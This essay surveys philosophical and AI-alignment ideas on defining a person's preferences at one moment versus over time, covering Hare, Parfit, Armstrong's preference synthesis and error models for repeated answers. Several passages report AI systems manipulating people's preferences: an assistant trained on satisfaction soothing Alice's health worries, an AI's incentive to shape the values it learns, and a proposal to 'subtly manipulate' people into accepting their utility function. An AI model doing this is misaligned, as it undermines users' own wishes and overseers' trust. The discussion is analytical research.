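# Defining a person's preferences at one moment or over time

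## One person with different preferences at different times

A preference is a comparison. Someone who prefers tea to coffee wants tea more, or would choose tea if offered both. Economists, moral philosophers, doctors and people who build AI systems all consult people's preferences, some to judge what would be good for a person and others to act on that person's behalf. But a person may well answer the same question differently in January and in March. If she does, nobody can say without qualification what she prefers until they have specified which answers count.

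*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells the assistant to disregard that and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot both follow her original wish and respect what she wants when she orders.

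### The date of a preference and the date of its object

Alice's two messages are easier to compare if we date both the preference and its object, the thing the preference is about. Suppose she gives the instruction in January and places the order in March. The instruction expresses a January preference about all her future meals, while the order expresses a March preference about one meal in March. January Alice and March Alice disagree about that meal, but they may not disagree about January's meals.

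The British philosopher R. M. Hare named these combinations in *Moral Thinking* (1981), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains them. A now-for-now preference is one a person has now about her present situation. A now-for-then preference is one she has now about what happens at another time, as when January Alice wants March to be free of burgers. A then-for-then preference is one she has at that other time about that same time, such as March Alice's wish for a burger in March. Hare needed the distinction because he thought moral judgement requires weighing everyone's preferences impartially, so he had to say which of a person's preferences count.

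A person can also have preferences about the past. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the example of someone who wishes today that he had not spent all his money on the lottery yesterday, along with a future-directed example, the wish that the doctor will tell him the truth at tomorrow's appointment. He adds that "now" can mean a period, not only an instant.

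In *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, Moreno (2025) presents an example from Thomas Nagel in a small table, using a layout from the philosopher Krister Bykvist. A person favours adventure over quiet when young and quiet over adventure when old, and lives accordingly, with an adventurous youth and a quiet old age. Moreno assigns each attitude a number to show how favourable or unfavourable it is.

| | Adventurous life in youth | Quiet life in old age |
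|---|---|---|
| Young self | +10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | +7 |

The rows show when the person holds a preference, and the columns show the period it is about. Seen from youth, the +10 is a now-for-now preference, the −5 a now-for-then preference and the +7 a then-for-then preference. The −3 is the old self's dislike of a youth that is already over. The +10 and the +7 do not conflict, since they concern different decades and one life can satisfy both. Conflict arises only within a column, where the two selves judge the same period differently. Likewise, the assistant faces a conflict in Alice's case only because January Alice had a view about March.

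A now-for-now preference is also easy to mistake for a now-for-then preference. Moreno imagines a young person who loves grapes and knows that she will dislike them in old age. If someone asks her about having grapes when she is old, she may well answer warmly, but she is probably thinking of how much she would enjoy them today. She does not care whether her old self eats grapes, so her answer expresses a now-for-now preference even though the question was about the future. Alice's instruction does express a now-for-then preference, because she acted in January for the sake of what would happen later.

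A "self" here is a person as she is at one time or over one short period. Philosophers also call this a "time-slice". Moreno uses "self" only for convenience and does not suggest that the young self and the old self are two people. In her usage, a self lasts as long as the relevant set of values does.

### Preferences, numbers and ways of finding out

The opening explanation of "preference" combined desiring something more with being disposed to choose it, but a person can do one without the other. In abstracts from *Preferences*, a collection edited by Fehige and Wessels (1998), Richard Brandt defines preferring as "desiring more", while Allan Gibbard notes that classical decision theory treats a preference as a disposition to choose. In March, Alice is disposed to choose the burger, but she may still desire her health more as she orders it. Her January and March preferences therefore differ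 under the classical notion Gibbard describes, but might not under Brandt's definition.

Elicitation means finding out people's preferences, either by asking them (stated preferences) or by observing what they choose (revealed preferences). Each elicitation happens at a particular time, so it reaches only the person's self at that time, whatever period the question is about. A researcher can ask January Alice what March Alice will want, but the answer is still January Alice's prediction.

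A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. Its counterpart in machine learning is the reward function, the score that developers train a system to maximise. Carroll and colleagues observe that existing techniques for aligning AI systems with people's wishes model those wishes with one reward function that never changes. Modelling Alice's preferences requires at least two. Even then, a +10 from the young self and a +7 from the old self means that the young self cared more only if both selves use the same scale, and that scale has to be justified.

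People also have preferences about their preferences. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book on how to decide when one's values will change, describes Giang, who values seriousness and has no time for frivolity. Giang would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does, and he expects that spending time with her would change him in this way. His wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or about how much one's preferences should count. Alice's January message contains one too. Besides wanting healthy meals in March, she wants the assistant to give no weight to a March request for anything else. A person could easily have the first wish without the second and say, "I hope I'll eat well in March, but if I ask for a burger, get me one."

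### Five reasons why two answers may differ

Suppose that a person has answered the same question twice and the answers do not match. At least five different things may have happened.

- Random error: a man who likes two wallpapers about equally picks the green one on Monday and the grey one on Tuesday.
- A taste that depends on circumstances: a woman asks for soup in January and salad in July.
- New information: a diner orders the mussels, hears that they arrived three days ago, and switches to the pasta.
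- Greater impatience as a reward comes near: on Monday a man puts himself down for fruit at Friday's lunch, and on Friday, with the trolley beside him, he takes the cake.
- A change in what the person values: Blandine, one of Pettigrew's characters, wanted for years to play in a band and express emotion through music; she no longer values the emotional side of life and is set on studying particle physics.

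In the wallpaper case, the man has one attitude, near-indifference, and his two answers are imperfect measurements of it. An average of his answers over many Mondays and Tuesdays would measure that attitude more accurately than either answer alone. It would not override his wishes on either day, because he never had a settled wish for grey.

The woman prefers soup when it is cold and salad when it is hot, and she would have said so in either month. Her ranking has not changed, so averaging the soup and the salad would be silly. Instead, the options should be described fully, including the weather. Some apparent changes over a lifetime can be handled the same way. Pettigrew's Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension scheme this month and receive, if he lives to ninety, a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park. He would love the trip today but probably would not at ninety. If what Erik wants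 from theme parks is enjoyment, then one steady preference explains both attitudes, and he has good reason to decline the offer.

In the restaurant example, the later answer should count for more, because the diner wanted fresh food all along and the first order was a poor way to get it. Brandt holds that a preference is open to rational criticism when reflection on the facts would change it, and he lists false or unjustified beliefs among the sources of such preferences. So when there is evidence that a person changed their answer because of a relevant discovery, a method can discard the earlier answer with little concern, since the earlier self would approve.

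The man at the cake trolley has learned nothing new since Monday; he is just closer to the cake. Philosophers call the underlying tendency near-bias, which *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* describes roughly as preferring a less pleasant experience because it is nearer in time. The popular example is the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one marshmallow at once or wait fifteen minutes for two. A child who takes the single marshmallow shows near-bias in one choice, while the lunch example needs two choices, one made well ahead and one close up, with the ranking reversed between them. Trusting the later answer worked for the diner, but it is not obviously right here, since the man may well ask for fruit again when choosing for next Friday. People disagree about whether his Monday or his Friday choice better represents what he wants. Either way, the record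 must show how far ahead he was choosing, or the difference between his answers will look like noise.

None of these remedies resolves Blandine's case. Further questions would only confirm both answers, and neither new facts nor a fuller description of the two careers would make her two selves agree. Pettigrew's Fernando can foresee the same kind of conflict. His pension scheme will give a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires, if he signs now and gives up any right to reverse the decision. He wants to sign, but he knows that in retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. His present and future selves are both informed and sincere, so choosing between them requires deciding whose preferences matter, and no amount of measurement can replace that decision.

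Pettigrew mentions several causes of changes of this last sort: choices, as when someone joins a police force and comes to value conformity; unchosen events, such as the diagnosis of a grave illness; and the gradual changes in character that ordinarily come with age. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a 2021 post on the blog Open for Debate, he adds emigration and cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that migrants' values shift towards those of the society they join.

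Confusing noise with a change of values causes errors either way. If Blandine's two answers are treated as noise and averaged, the result describes her as mildly keen on both music and physics, which she was at neither time. If the wallpaper answers are treated as changes of values, the room will be redecorated every week. Yet the answers alone rarely show which case applies. Alice's order for fast food is consistent with all five causes: she may have tapped the wrong button, it may be her birthday, her doctor may have given her the all-clear, she may have smelled the takeaway, or she may have stopped caring so much about her health. The formal model that Carroll and colleagues build on her case does not distinguish these causes either. It assigns a person at each moment a "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations.

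In the second half of Alice's story, the assistant causes the change. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health does this better than urging her to eat well. It soothes her, and Alice ends up content but still eating badly. Carroll and colleagues point out that by the end Alice endorses what happened, though her initial self might find it horrifying and call it manipulation. This is an example of influence, which is a change in someone's preferences that would not have happened without the system or person acting on them. Influence can work through several of the causes above, since an assistant may pass on true information, offer false comfort or slowly alter what a person cares about. It also makes this problem different from combining many people's wishes at one time, because the assistant meant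 to satisfy the preferences can help to produce them.

"Satisfaction" has two meanings in that story. As *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* explains, a desired event satisfies the desire simply by occurring, whether or not the person feels satisfied or even knows of it. Although Alice feels satisfied at the end, her January desire for a healthy life remains unsatisfied.

### Which moments, and who sets their weights

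To define what Alice wants, we must decide which moments to take her preferences from. Pettigrew lists several candidates: the moment of decision, the later time when the decision has its main effects, the values a person keeps for longest, or some mixture of past, present and future. A snapshot definition takes a person's preferences from her state at, or very near, one moment. A time-extended definition combines her preferences at several moments, so it must give her preferences at each moment a weight in the combined ranking.

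Rønnow-Rasmussen uses an example to test whether the strength of a preference alone determines how much weight it should get. Tom has inherited his parents' house and does not mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale. She recently changed her mind and now has some interest in selling, though it is weaker than her earlier opposition. If only strength counts, Tom should keep the house because of a wish his sister no longer has. Rønnow-Rasmussen suspects that most people would be reluctant to accept this.

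Someone also has to decide how much each moment counts. January Alice tried to do so by giving her later requests a weight of zero, but March Alice asks the assistant to cancel that arrangement. A company may decide for both of them when it chooses what to train the assistant to maximise. A philosopher may decide by theory. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, quotes Hare's requirement that a person's overriding preference now should be for the greatest satisfaction of her now-for-now and then-for-then preferences, and remarks that the move can easily look ad hoc. Under that requirement, January Alice's wish about March would have to give way to whatever March Alice wants in March, although January Alice asked for the opposite.

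## Defining preferences from a single moment

A snapshot definition is attractive because at any one moment there is only one self to consult. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a detailed procedure for constructing one. It takes a human at or around a time t and produces one utility function to represent that person's preferences at t, which an AI system would then act on. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an interview about the proposal, Armstrong explains that he wants an adequate synthesis, not an ideal one, because people's preferences contradict each other and even philosophers disagree about how to reconcile them.

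### From mental models to a utility function

Armstrong assumes that preferences reside in the mental models people use when they judge one thing better than another. He presents this as a choice about how to define preferences, not a conclusion the facts force on us. He does not start from behaviour because it fits too many explanations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that people's behaviour cannot reveal both what they want and how well they pursue it. The man who put himself down for fruit on Monday and took cake on Friday may want cake and have chosen well on Friday, or he may want fruit and have chosen badly. Even a complete record of his lunches would fit both accounts, so someone has to add an assumption.

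The basic unit is a partial preference, which compares two situations that differ in one respect, within a model that leaves out almost everything else. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema would like a friend to come, and her model contains the film, herself and the friend's presence or absence. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong represents such judgements with a function J. If J(A, B) is positive, she ranks A above B, and the size of the number represents the intensity of the preference, though he admits that intensity is hard to define. Swapping the two situations reverses the sign, so J(B, A) = −J(A, B). J has no value for most pairs, because she has never compared them.

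People have few of these judgements in mind at any given moment. Armstrong observes that while writing about the problem he was thinking about how to explain it, not about politics or his taste in music, though he could have answered questions on either. He fills the gaps with one-step hypotheticals, which are small prompts, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background, that would lead the person to use a particular model and make a judgement within it. She only has to think about the prompt, not answer it. It may raise something new to her, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, but it has to be short to avoid persuading her of a view.

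Armstrong also requires each prompt to be the first in its period. This is possible with thousands of prompts because the AI doesn't actually ask them, but estimates how the person would respond to each one if none of the others had happened. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) accepts that an AI actually questioning someone about a violin could ask only one or two questions before her attitude to it changed and spoiled the later data. A reader asked whether the original answers might be the spoiled ones. This is a good question because, under a definition based on first reactions, further thought counts as contamination, yet many people trust their second thoughts more.

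Some first reactions are also too complicated to count as one preference. *Simple and composite partial preferences* considers whether to give up a life to save a precious cathedral relic. The answer depends on how many people would enjoy the relic, how much they would enjoy the cathedral without it, and what else a life contains. Armstrong would break this reasoning into simple parts before combining them.

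The AI then groups similar partial preferences and extends them to situations the person has not considered. Next, it puts them on a common scale. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong favours giving the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0, though he has found no method with all the properties he wants. Finally, the AI multiplies each preference by its intensity and adds the results.

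Suppose Alice is choosing between three meals. She rates them 9, 6 and 3 for taste and 0, 8 and 10 for health. Both sets of ratings average 6, so Armstrong's rule rescales them as follows.

| | Burger | Pasta | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Health | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum with health weighted three times as heavily | −3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

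With equal weights, pasta wins as the compromise, although it comes first on neither scale. The last row shows the effect of a meta-preference. If Alice wants to be someone who cares more about her health, the health ratings get more weight, and salad wins if the increase is large enough. Armstrong's default does not favour long-term wishes over short-term ones, but it allows a person's meta-preferences to do so, and he expects that many people's will. A weak meta-preference need not outweigh a strong ordinary preference, so pasta might still win if Alice only vaguely aspires to eat better.

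The procedure makes an exception for preferences about what sort of person to be, such as wanting to believe only the truth. Armstrong thinks these are more fragile than preferences about the world, so he combines them in a way that prevents large losses on any one of them. He also removes preferences that rest on factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person only because he mistakenly thinks it will make him happy and respected, the synthesis keeps his desires for happiness and respect but removes his desire to date that person. It does not remove cruelty or selfishness, so a bigot's utility function will include his bigoted preferences.

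Armstrong began revising parts of this within months. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* notes that his original definition could not express a simple thought such as "the more people smile, the better the world is". *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* makes a more serious correction, giving an example in which the weighted sum assigns A and B the same utility even though the only direct comparison ranks A higher. More hypothetical questions might supply the missing comparisons, but until they do, the sum can fail to reflect a clear preference.

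### Why Armstrong fixes the time

Armstrong describes human values as contradictory, underdefined, changeable and open to manipulation. Fixing t removes the changeability, since values cannot change at a single time, and reduces the opportunity for manipulation. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent that acts on its current values while learning its future ones has a motive to interfere with what it learns. An AI that must satisfy whatever Alice comes to want could do well by making her want something easy to provide. If it must satisfy only the wants she has this week, it has little time to change them. But it still has some, and asking her about a preference can create one she didn't have, so Armstrong relies on separate techniques to remove the AI's incentive to influence her answers.

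In the interview, Armstrong defends using present preferences rather than later ones by saying that we have to pick some preferences and "may as well take now". Enough pressure could turn him into a Nazi, and other pressures could turn him into a saint. He needs a standard to decide which of these possible selves to consult, and at least part of it has to come from what he already values. This is a good argument against deferring to all one's future selves, but it does not show that they should have no say. Armstrong accepts this, and would let the procedure average his current preferences with his "reasonable" future ones if somebody could define "reasonable".

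A definition must also specify how long the moment lasts. In *One-step hypothetical preferences* Armstrong widens it to about a week, since some moments are bad for reflection. Section 4.1 of the research agenda suggests averaging the utility function over a short or longer period. According to the agenda, a shorter period makes the result depend more on momentary urges, while a longer one leaves more room for manipulation or drift. For example, a utility function taken just before lunch may mostly reflect hunger, and one averaged over ten years may include values that the person has abandoned or that an AI has taught her.

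Averaging a person's preferences over a week already defines them over a short period rather than at a single moment, because preferences from both Monday and Thursday count. Armstrong can ignore this if people's values rarely change within a week, but he gives no reason for choosing a week over some other length of time.

An earlier scheme of Armstrong's, in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), looked much further ahead. The AI estimates how strongly a person would hold each value at later dates, counts distant dates less, and averages over possible futures. It uses only futures in which the person thinks about the matter and develops her values "naturally", without undue influence from the AI. In Armstrong's example, a person has no view on liposuction. She would come to oppose it if told that lazy people use it to cheat, and to approve of it if told that efficient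 people use it to optimise, so the AI averages over both possibilities.

The 2018 scheme can catch mistakes that a snapshot may miss. A man may want to be slim because he expects it to make him happy, and the AI can foresee that slimness alone will disappoint him. But the AI may also foresee that he will find dieting unpleasant and give it up, and so give his current wish little weight. January Alice would object to that, since she asked for help because she expected to weaken. Averaging can also produce a value that the person will never hold. If someone is equally likely to end up at either of two extremes, the AI aims for the middle, which either future self will disagree with. Armstrong said at the time that the definition of a natural future was vitally important and that he did not yet have one. The 2019 version needs that definition much less because it makes little use of the future.

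### What one moment already contains

A snapshot can represent more than wishes about the present. January Alice's wish for healthy meals in March is a now-for-then preference, so a snapshot taken in January includes it. Armstrong's utility functions can also depend on history, which allows for preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead, and can include conditional preferences, such as "I want to eat something different from what I've eaten so far this week". If a person's January snapshot includes a preference for variety, she can therefore have different meals in February without anyone consulting her February self.

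Armstrong uses an example about fruit. Suppose I want apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but I wrongly believe I will still want apples. If someone asks me now which fruit to order for tomorrow, I will say apples, even though I will want oranges by then. People do mispredict their tastes in this way. Armstrong considers the example a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time.

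In theory, he adds, a single moment could still give the right answer if today's self has the meta-preference "I want to be able to follow my different tastes at different times". The AI would then predict tomorrow's taste and order oranges. But today's self supplies only the instruction to follow tomorrow's taste, so the AI would have to learn that taste from another source, such as past shopping, knowledge of how people tire of apples, or a question tomorrow morning. This also fails for anyone who lacks the meta-preference or holds it too weakly to outweigh the direct request for apples.

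A commenter on *One-step hypothetical preferences* uses the same fruit to question J. If a person ranks apples above oranges today and oranges above apples tomorrow, J seems to have opposite signs for the same pair. The natural fix is to make the preference conditional on the day or on what she has eaten recently. The commenter accepts this but worries that if nobody at first noticed the condition in such an easy example, an AI built on the formalism may overlook many others.

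In a second test the future self is further away. Armstrong imagines a person, X, who is not poor, and distinguishes three claims:

- If X were poor, X would put consumption before saving.
- X now thinks, "If I were poor, I would put saving before consumption."
- X now thinks, "If I were poor, I'd have my personal accountant draw up the best plan for poor people."

We can discard the thought about the accountant because it depends on a false picture of poverty. The wish to save is a genuine now-for-then preference, but X would lose it on becoming poor and might then resent an AI that enforced it. Armstrong still resists following the then-for-then preference for consumption instead, because X does not have that preference and may never have it. Medical bills, alcoholism and a bad investment might also each produce a different outlook, so an AI that could choose how X became poor could choose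 X's later preference.

Armstrong expects a good synthesis to reach an acceptable outcome whichever preference it favours, and he does not choose between them. He advises avoiding distant situations that are morally ambiguous. This advice is easy to follow in X's case, since hardly anyone wants to be poor. It helps Fernando less. He wants to leave part of his pension to charity but knows that in retirement he will want the money for his children. He cannot avoid retirement by treating it as an ambiguous distant situation, and whether the AI honours the gift depends entirely on whether it follows his current preference or the one he will have in retirement.

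### The present-aim theory and time-slice rationality

So far the argument for the present has been mostly practical. Some philosophers hold on principle that only the present self's attitudes determine what it is rational for a person to do. Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), against the view that a rational person does whatever is best for her over her whole life. It runs roughly like this:

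1. Someone who holds that view already believes that a reason can apply to one person and not to another. Alice's pleasure gives Alice a special reason to act, and gives her neighbour no such reason.
2. If a reason can depend on who is acting, it can also depend on when she is acting.
3. So what Alice has most reason to do now can depend on what she wants or values now. Her future wants need not count equally.

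This is the basis of what Parfit called the present-aim theory. In its simplest version, a person has most reason to do what would best fulfil her present desires. A second version uses the desires she would have now if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Armstrong's removal of factual mistakes resembles this. A third version, which Parfit thought the most plausible, allows that some desires are irrational in themselves and that reason may require others, possibly including some concern for one's own future.

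Most of the disagreement is about step 2. Parfit's opponent thinks a person should be impartial between times in her own life but may favour herself over other people, and so has to explain why times and people should be treated differently. A natural explanation is that Alice in January and Alice in March are the same person, while her neighbour is someone else. Parfit replied at length that personal identity is not the deep fact this explanation requires.

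Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) extends the idea to rational requirements in general and defends two principles. The first is that the attitudes a person ought to have at one time do not directly depend on the attitudes she has at other times. The second is that her beliefs about her own past or future attitudes should play the same role in her thinking as her beliefs about anyone else's. So when Fernando predicts that he will favour his children, he should treat the prediction like news of another informed person's opinion, which he may learn from but need not follow.

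One argument for these principles assumes that what is rational for a person depends on her perspective at the time. Past attitudes that have left no trace in her mind are not part of that perspective, so they cannot affect what is rational for her now. Another argument concerns cases where identity is uncertain. If a machine destroyed Alice and made two perfect copies, people could argue forever about whether either copy was Alice. It would be odd if neither copy could know what to believe until that question was settled. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), Sarah Moss states a similar position as two claims: what is rational for someone at a time depends entirely on her mental states at that time, and there are no further basic facts about rationality over longer periods.

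A common objection is that a person's earlier and later selves can each act rationally and still do badly between them. Suppose Fernando can move £1,000 from his children's fund to charity today, losing £200 of it in fees, and can make the opposite transfer on the same terms when he retires. Each transfer pleases the self who makes it, but together they leave both the charity and the children £200 worse off, which neither self wanted. Hedden's answer to such cases is that neither self could prevent both transfers, so each did the best it could and neither was irrational. This is a fair defence of Fernando, but it does not excuse an assistant who manages his money throughout, because the assistant can prevent both transfers.

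Thomas Nagel had argued for the opposite conclusion in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If a woman is going to Italy in a few weeks, she will have a reason to speak Italian when she gets there, and so she has a reason to start learning it today. Nagel thought she has this reason whether or not she cares today about her time in Italy. If she ignored it, he argued, she would be treating the present as the only real time in her life, when she knows it is one among many. A defender of the present-aim theory can reply that nearly everyone does care about such things now. Parfit could also point out that Nagel applies the same reasoning to other people, so anyone who uses it to defend concern for her own future has to explain why it should stop there.

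Nagel's argument works best when the present self does not disagree with the future one. The traveller sees nothing wrong with speaking Italian, but Fernando thinks his retired self will make the wrong choice, and the fact that retirement is as real as today does not show that he is mistaken.

Other philosophers defend norms that connect a person's attitudes across time. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that people with limited time for thought need to settle some questions in advance and not reopen them without a reason. On that view, January Alice's resolution is to some extent binding on March Alice because she made it. A time-slice theorist can accept the resolution as evidence, or as an intention Alice still has, but not as binding in itself. Abelard Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016), points out that we criticise people for how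 they form and reconsider their attitudes as well as for the combinations they hold at an instant. Reasoning takes time, so a theory confined to instants leaves much ordinary criticism unexplained.

Taking future selves into account creates its own problems, even for beliefs rather than preferences. *Aggregating utility across time* argues that if the accuracy of my next stage matters, the accuracy of later stages must matter too. But suppose a coin toss tonight decides whether I die soon after waking (heads) or live a long life (tails). A rule that maximises the average accuracy of my future beliefs favours waking up confident of heads. If I am right, I am right for all of my short remaining life, and if I am wrong, one mistaken morning barely lowers the average over a long life. Anyone who combines selves over time has to choose a formula, and a simple average can recommend absurd things,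 such as being confident for this terrible reason.

The present-aim theory and time-slice rationality support Armstrong's proposal less than one might expect. They concern what a person ought to do or believe, while his proposal concerns what somebody else should do for that person. They also give authority to whichever self is acting, which in March is March Alice. An assistant that applied them consistently would take a new snapshot of Alice's preferences whenever it acted, and would drop January's instructions as soon as she stopped agreeing with them. Keeping January's utility function in force through March requires a further argument, such as the risk of manipulation or the value of letting people make commitments.

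### Locking in an unreflective self

A powerful AI that kept January's function in force permanently could fix a person's values before she, or anyone else, had worked out how to reflect well. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about philosophy and AI, raised this worry in a 2019 exchange with Armstrong, whose scheme lets each person's existing meta-preferences determine her final values. Dai argued that many people have thought little about ethics and that many have what look like terrible meta-preferences. He also wanted to leave open the possibility of moral truths that do not depend on what people now think. If such truths exist, they might shape only a small part of the future under Armstrong's scheme.

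Dai said he would worry less if the person were William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on moral uncertainty. But MacAskill tries to discover his values by doing philosophy, so an AI would have to learn from him how to do philosophy in order to extract his meta-preferences correctly. Dai considers that a separate unsolved problem and doubts that standard machine learning can solve it.

Armstrong replied that where people's meta-preferences seem terrible, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. He treated meta-preferences that are ignorant but confident as a separate problem, which he was still working on. If there were strong evidence for some moral truth, he said, the designers could include it in the procedure or tell people about it, which would affect their preferences. He predicted that MacAskill would see why the AI had built the utility function it did but would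 find parts of it ad hoc, which is what Armstrong means by "adequate". The disagreement seems to be mainly about how bad it is to miss the best outcome. Armstrong doubts that a best outcome exists, so he mainly wants to avoid disasters. Dai thinks one may exist, and that permanently missing it could itself be a disaster. In more recent comments, Dai still asks for a breakthrough in understanding how to reflect on values, one convincing enough that everyone ends up agreeing with it.

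The objection does not require a belief in moral truth, because many people want to become better in ways they cannot yet specify. Armstrong accommodates some of this desire. A person may already want to become an anarchist if anarchism turns out to make humanity flourish, and the AI can satisfy that wish as evidence comes in. People can also learn new skills, and take on roles or make agreements that change how they behave. The procedure could even make someone's values less selfish according to a schedule, but Armstrong calls that a cheat, because the person would already know where they would end up. He tells the interviewer that these devices do not cover everything he means by moral improvement, and that "there is a large hole in there".

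Armstrong uses a thought experiment to explain why he doesn't fill this gap with repeated self-improvement. A man wants to be more compassionate, and so does each improved version of him. His concern spreads to insects and then to rocks, until he removes humanity to protect the mountains. Each self approves of the step it takes, but the original man would be appalled. Armstrong suggests that each later version should also have to satisfy the standards of the first. Keeping a snapshot therefore has an advantage even in a scheme that permits change. But the first self may be wrong about the matters on which it would refuse to change. Holding a slave-owner to his original standards would keep him from valuing rocks above people, but it would also keep him from becoming an abolitionist.

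Armstrong also expects people to reject a utility function because a machine assigned it to them, whatever it contains. The research agenda suggests involving them in its construction, which seems sensible, but adds that we might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" their preferences towards the result. The short window was meant to keep the AI from influencing people's preferences, which is hard to reconcile with letting it change them until people accept its account of what they want.

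### Other uses of a starting moment

Two older proposals also start with people as they are at some time, but take the answer from imagined later versions of them. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. Paul Christiano's 2012 proposal, indirect normativity, places a precise model of a person in a simulated environment with ample time and computing power, and uses the utility function the simulated person eventually settles on.

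Armstrong describes his hypotheticals as the "very first tentative step" of Yudkowsky's extrapolation. He stops there because the order in which people hear arguments can change the preferences they end up with, and because long reflection may lead them far from their original preferences. Dai has the opposite worry, that a person who has taken only one step may still be badly mistaken. The starting moment matters in all three schemes, but a poor choice of moment is easier to correct in Yudkowsky's and Christiano's, provided the reflection goes well.

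Armstrong put the chance that his agenda could lead to safe AI at a little over 10 per cent, and the chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches at 95 per cent. In October 2019 he published *Full toy model for preference learning*, where he applied the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences and suggested that there may be a cleaner way to combine them. By the time of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he was concentrating on what happens when the concepts behind a goal stop fitting the world. He wants an AI to extend the concepts in people's goals much as physicists kept a slightly changed concept of energy after relativity. He has since described the task as having an AI construct "reasonable extensions of human values". A snapshot of a person's preferences can supply the values to be extended, but the person may have no opinion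 at that moment on which extensions are reasonable.

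## Telling random error from real change in repeated answers

Any definition of a person's preferences has to start from her answers or choices, and a single answer may be a slip. Most surveys ask each question once, which is safe only if the person would give the same answer next week, provided nothing relevant had changed. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the risk with a doctor who one day wants medical resources shared fairly between hospitals, and the next day wants them sent wherever they will treat the most patients. A researcher who asked only on the first day would conclude that the doctor firmly believes in fairness. Psychologists routinely give people the same questionnaire twice to check whether their answers are stable, but researchers who survey people's moral views to train AI systems rarely do.

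Asking someone the same question twice shows whether her answers differ, but not why. In the simplest model, nothing about the person changes. She has a usual answer to a question with two options, and each time she gives it with probability p, whatever she said before. Her two answers differ if she gives the usual one first and the other one second, or the reverse. Each order has probability p(1 − p), so the chance of a mismatch is 2p(1 − p). If she departs from her usual answer one time in ten, p is 0.9 and she has an 18 per cent chance of contradicting herself, although her preference does not change. The man who likes two wallpapers equally has a p of 0.5 and contradicts himself half the time, which is the most this model allows.

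If a researcher asks n times, the chance that the answers are not all the same is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.9 it rises quickly:

| Times asked | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one answer differs | 18% | 27% | 41% | 52% | 65% |

How much people seem to change their answers depends on which figure a study reports. If a person's preference stays the same and she gives her usual answer with probability p = 0.9, then 10 per cent of her answers depart from the usual one, 18 per cent of pairs of answers differ, and there is a 41 per cent chance that she will appear to have changed her mind at least once in five askings.

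### Comparing answers within and between sessions

To separate error from change, a researcher can ask the same question twice in one session and again in a later one. People's preferences seldom change within twenty minutes, so mismatches within a session give an estimate of error. If mismatches between sessions are no more common than those within a session, error is enough to explain them. If they are more common, something about the person has probably changed.

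Suppose answers differ 18 per cent of the time within a session and 34 per cent of the time between sessions. Call the within-session rate d, and let c be the probability that a person's usual answer has reversed by the next session. If it has not reversed, her answers still differ at the rate d. If it has, they differ at the rate 1 − d, because they match only when she makes an error in exactly one of the two sessions. The between-session rate is therefore (1 − c)d + c(1 − d), or d + c(1 − 2d). Solving 0.18 + 0.64c = 0.34 gives c = 0.25, so about a quarter of the usual answers have reversed.

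Psychologists call models of this kind true-and-error models. Birnbaum (2013) traces them to a 1971 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who asked whether error could explain why people ranked lotteries differently under two methods of evaluation. The fixed-preference model is the special case in which a person has one true set of preferences throughout.

Other researchers do not assume that preferences stay fixed within a session. Birnbaum contrasts his approach with the one in Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), who suppose that a person draws at random from a mixture of preference orders each time she chooses. On their account, two conflicting answers may both be free of error. The mismatch rate for one question is not enough to tell these accounts apart, but the pattern across many questions can help. If a woman gives the same answers to ten related questions all Monday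 and the opposite answers to all ten throughout Thursday, she probably did not draw each answer independently.

Memory can bias the comparison, because someone who recognises a question from ten minutes ago may repeat her answer to seem consistent, but is less likely to remember it three days later. Suppose that nobody's preferences change, p is 0.9, and people copy their earlier answer half the time within a session but never between sessions. The within-session rate falls from 18 to 9 per cent while the between-session rate stays at 18, and the formula then implies that 11 per cent of usual answers have reversed. Researchers can reduce this problem by mixing repeated questions in with many others and changing how they look. A mood that lasts a whole session is harder to deal with. It affects both of that day's answers alike, so it looks like a change of preference even if it has gone by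 the next morning.

### The same kidney patients in ten sessions

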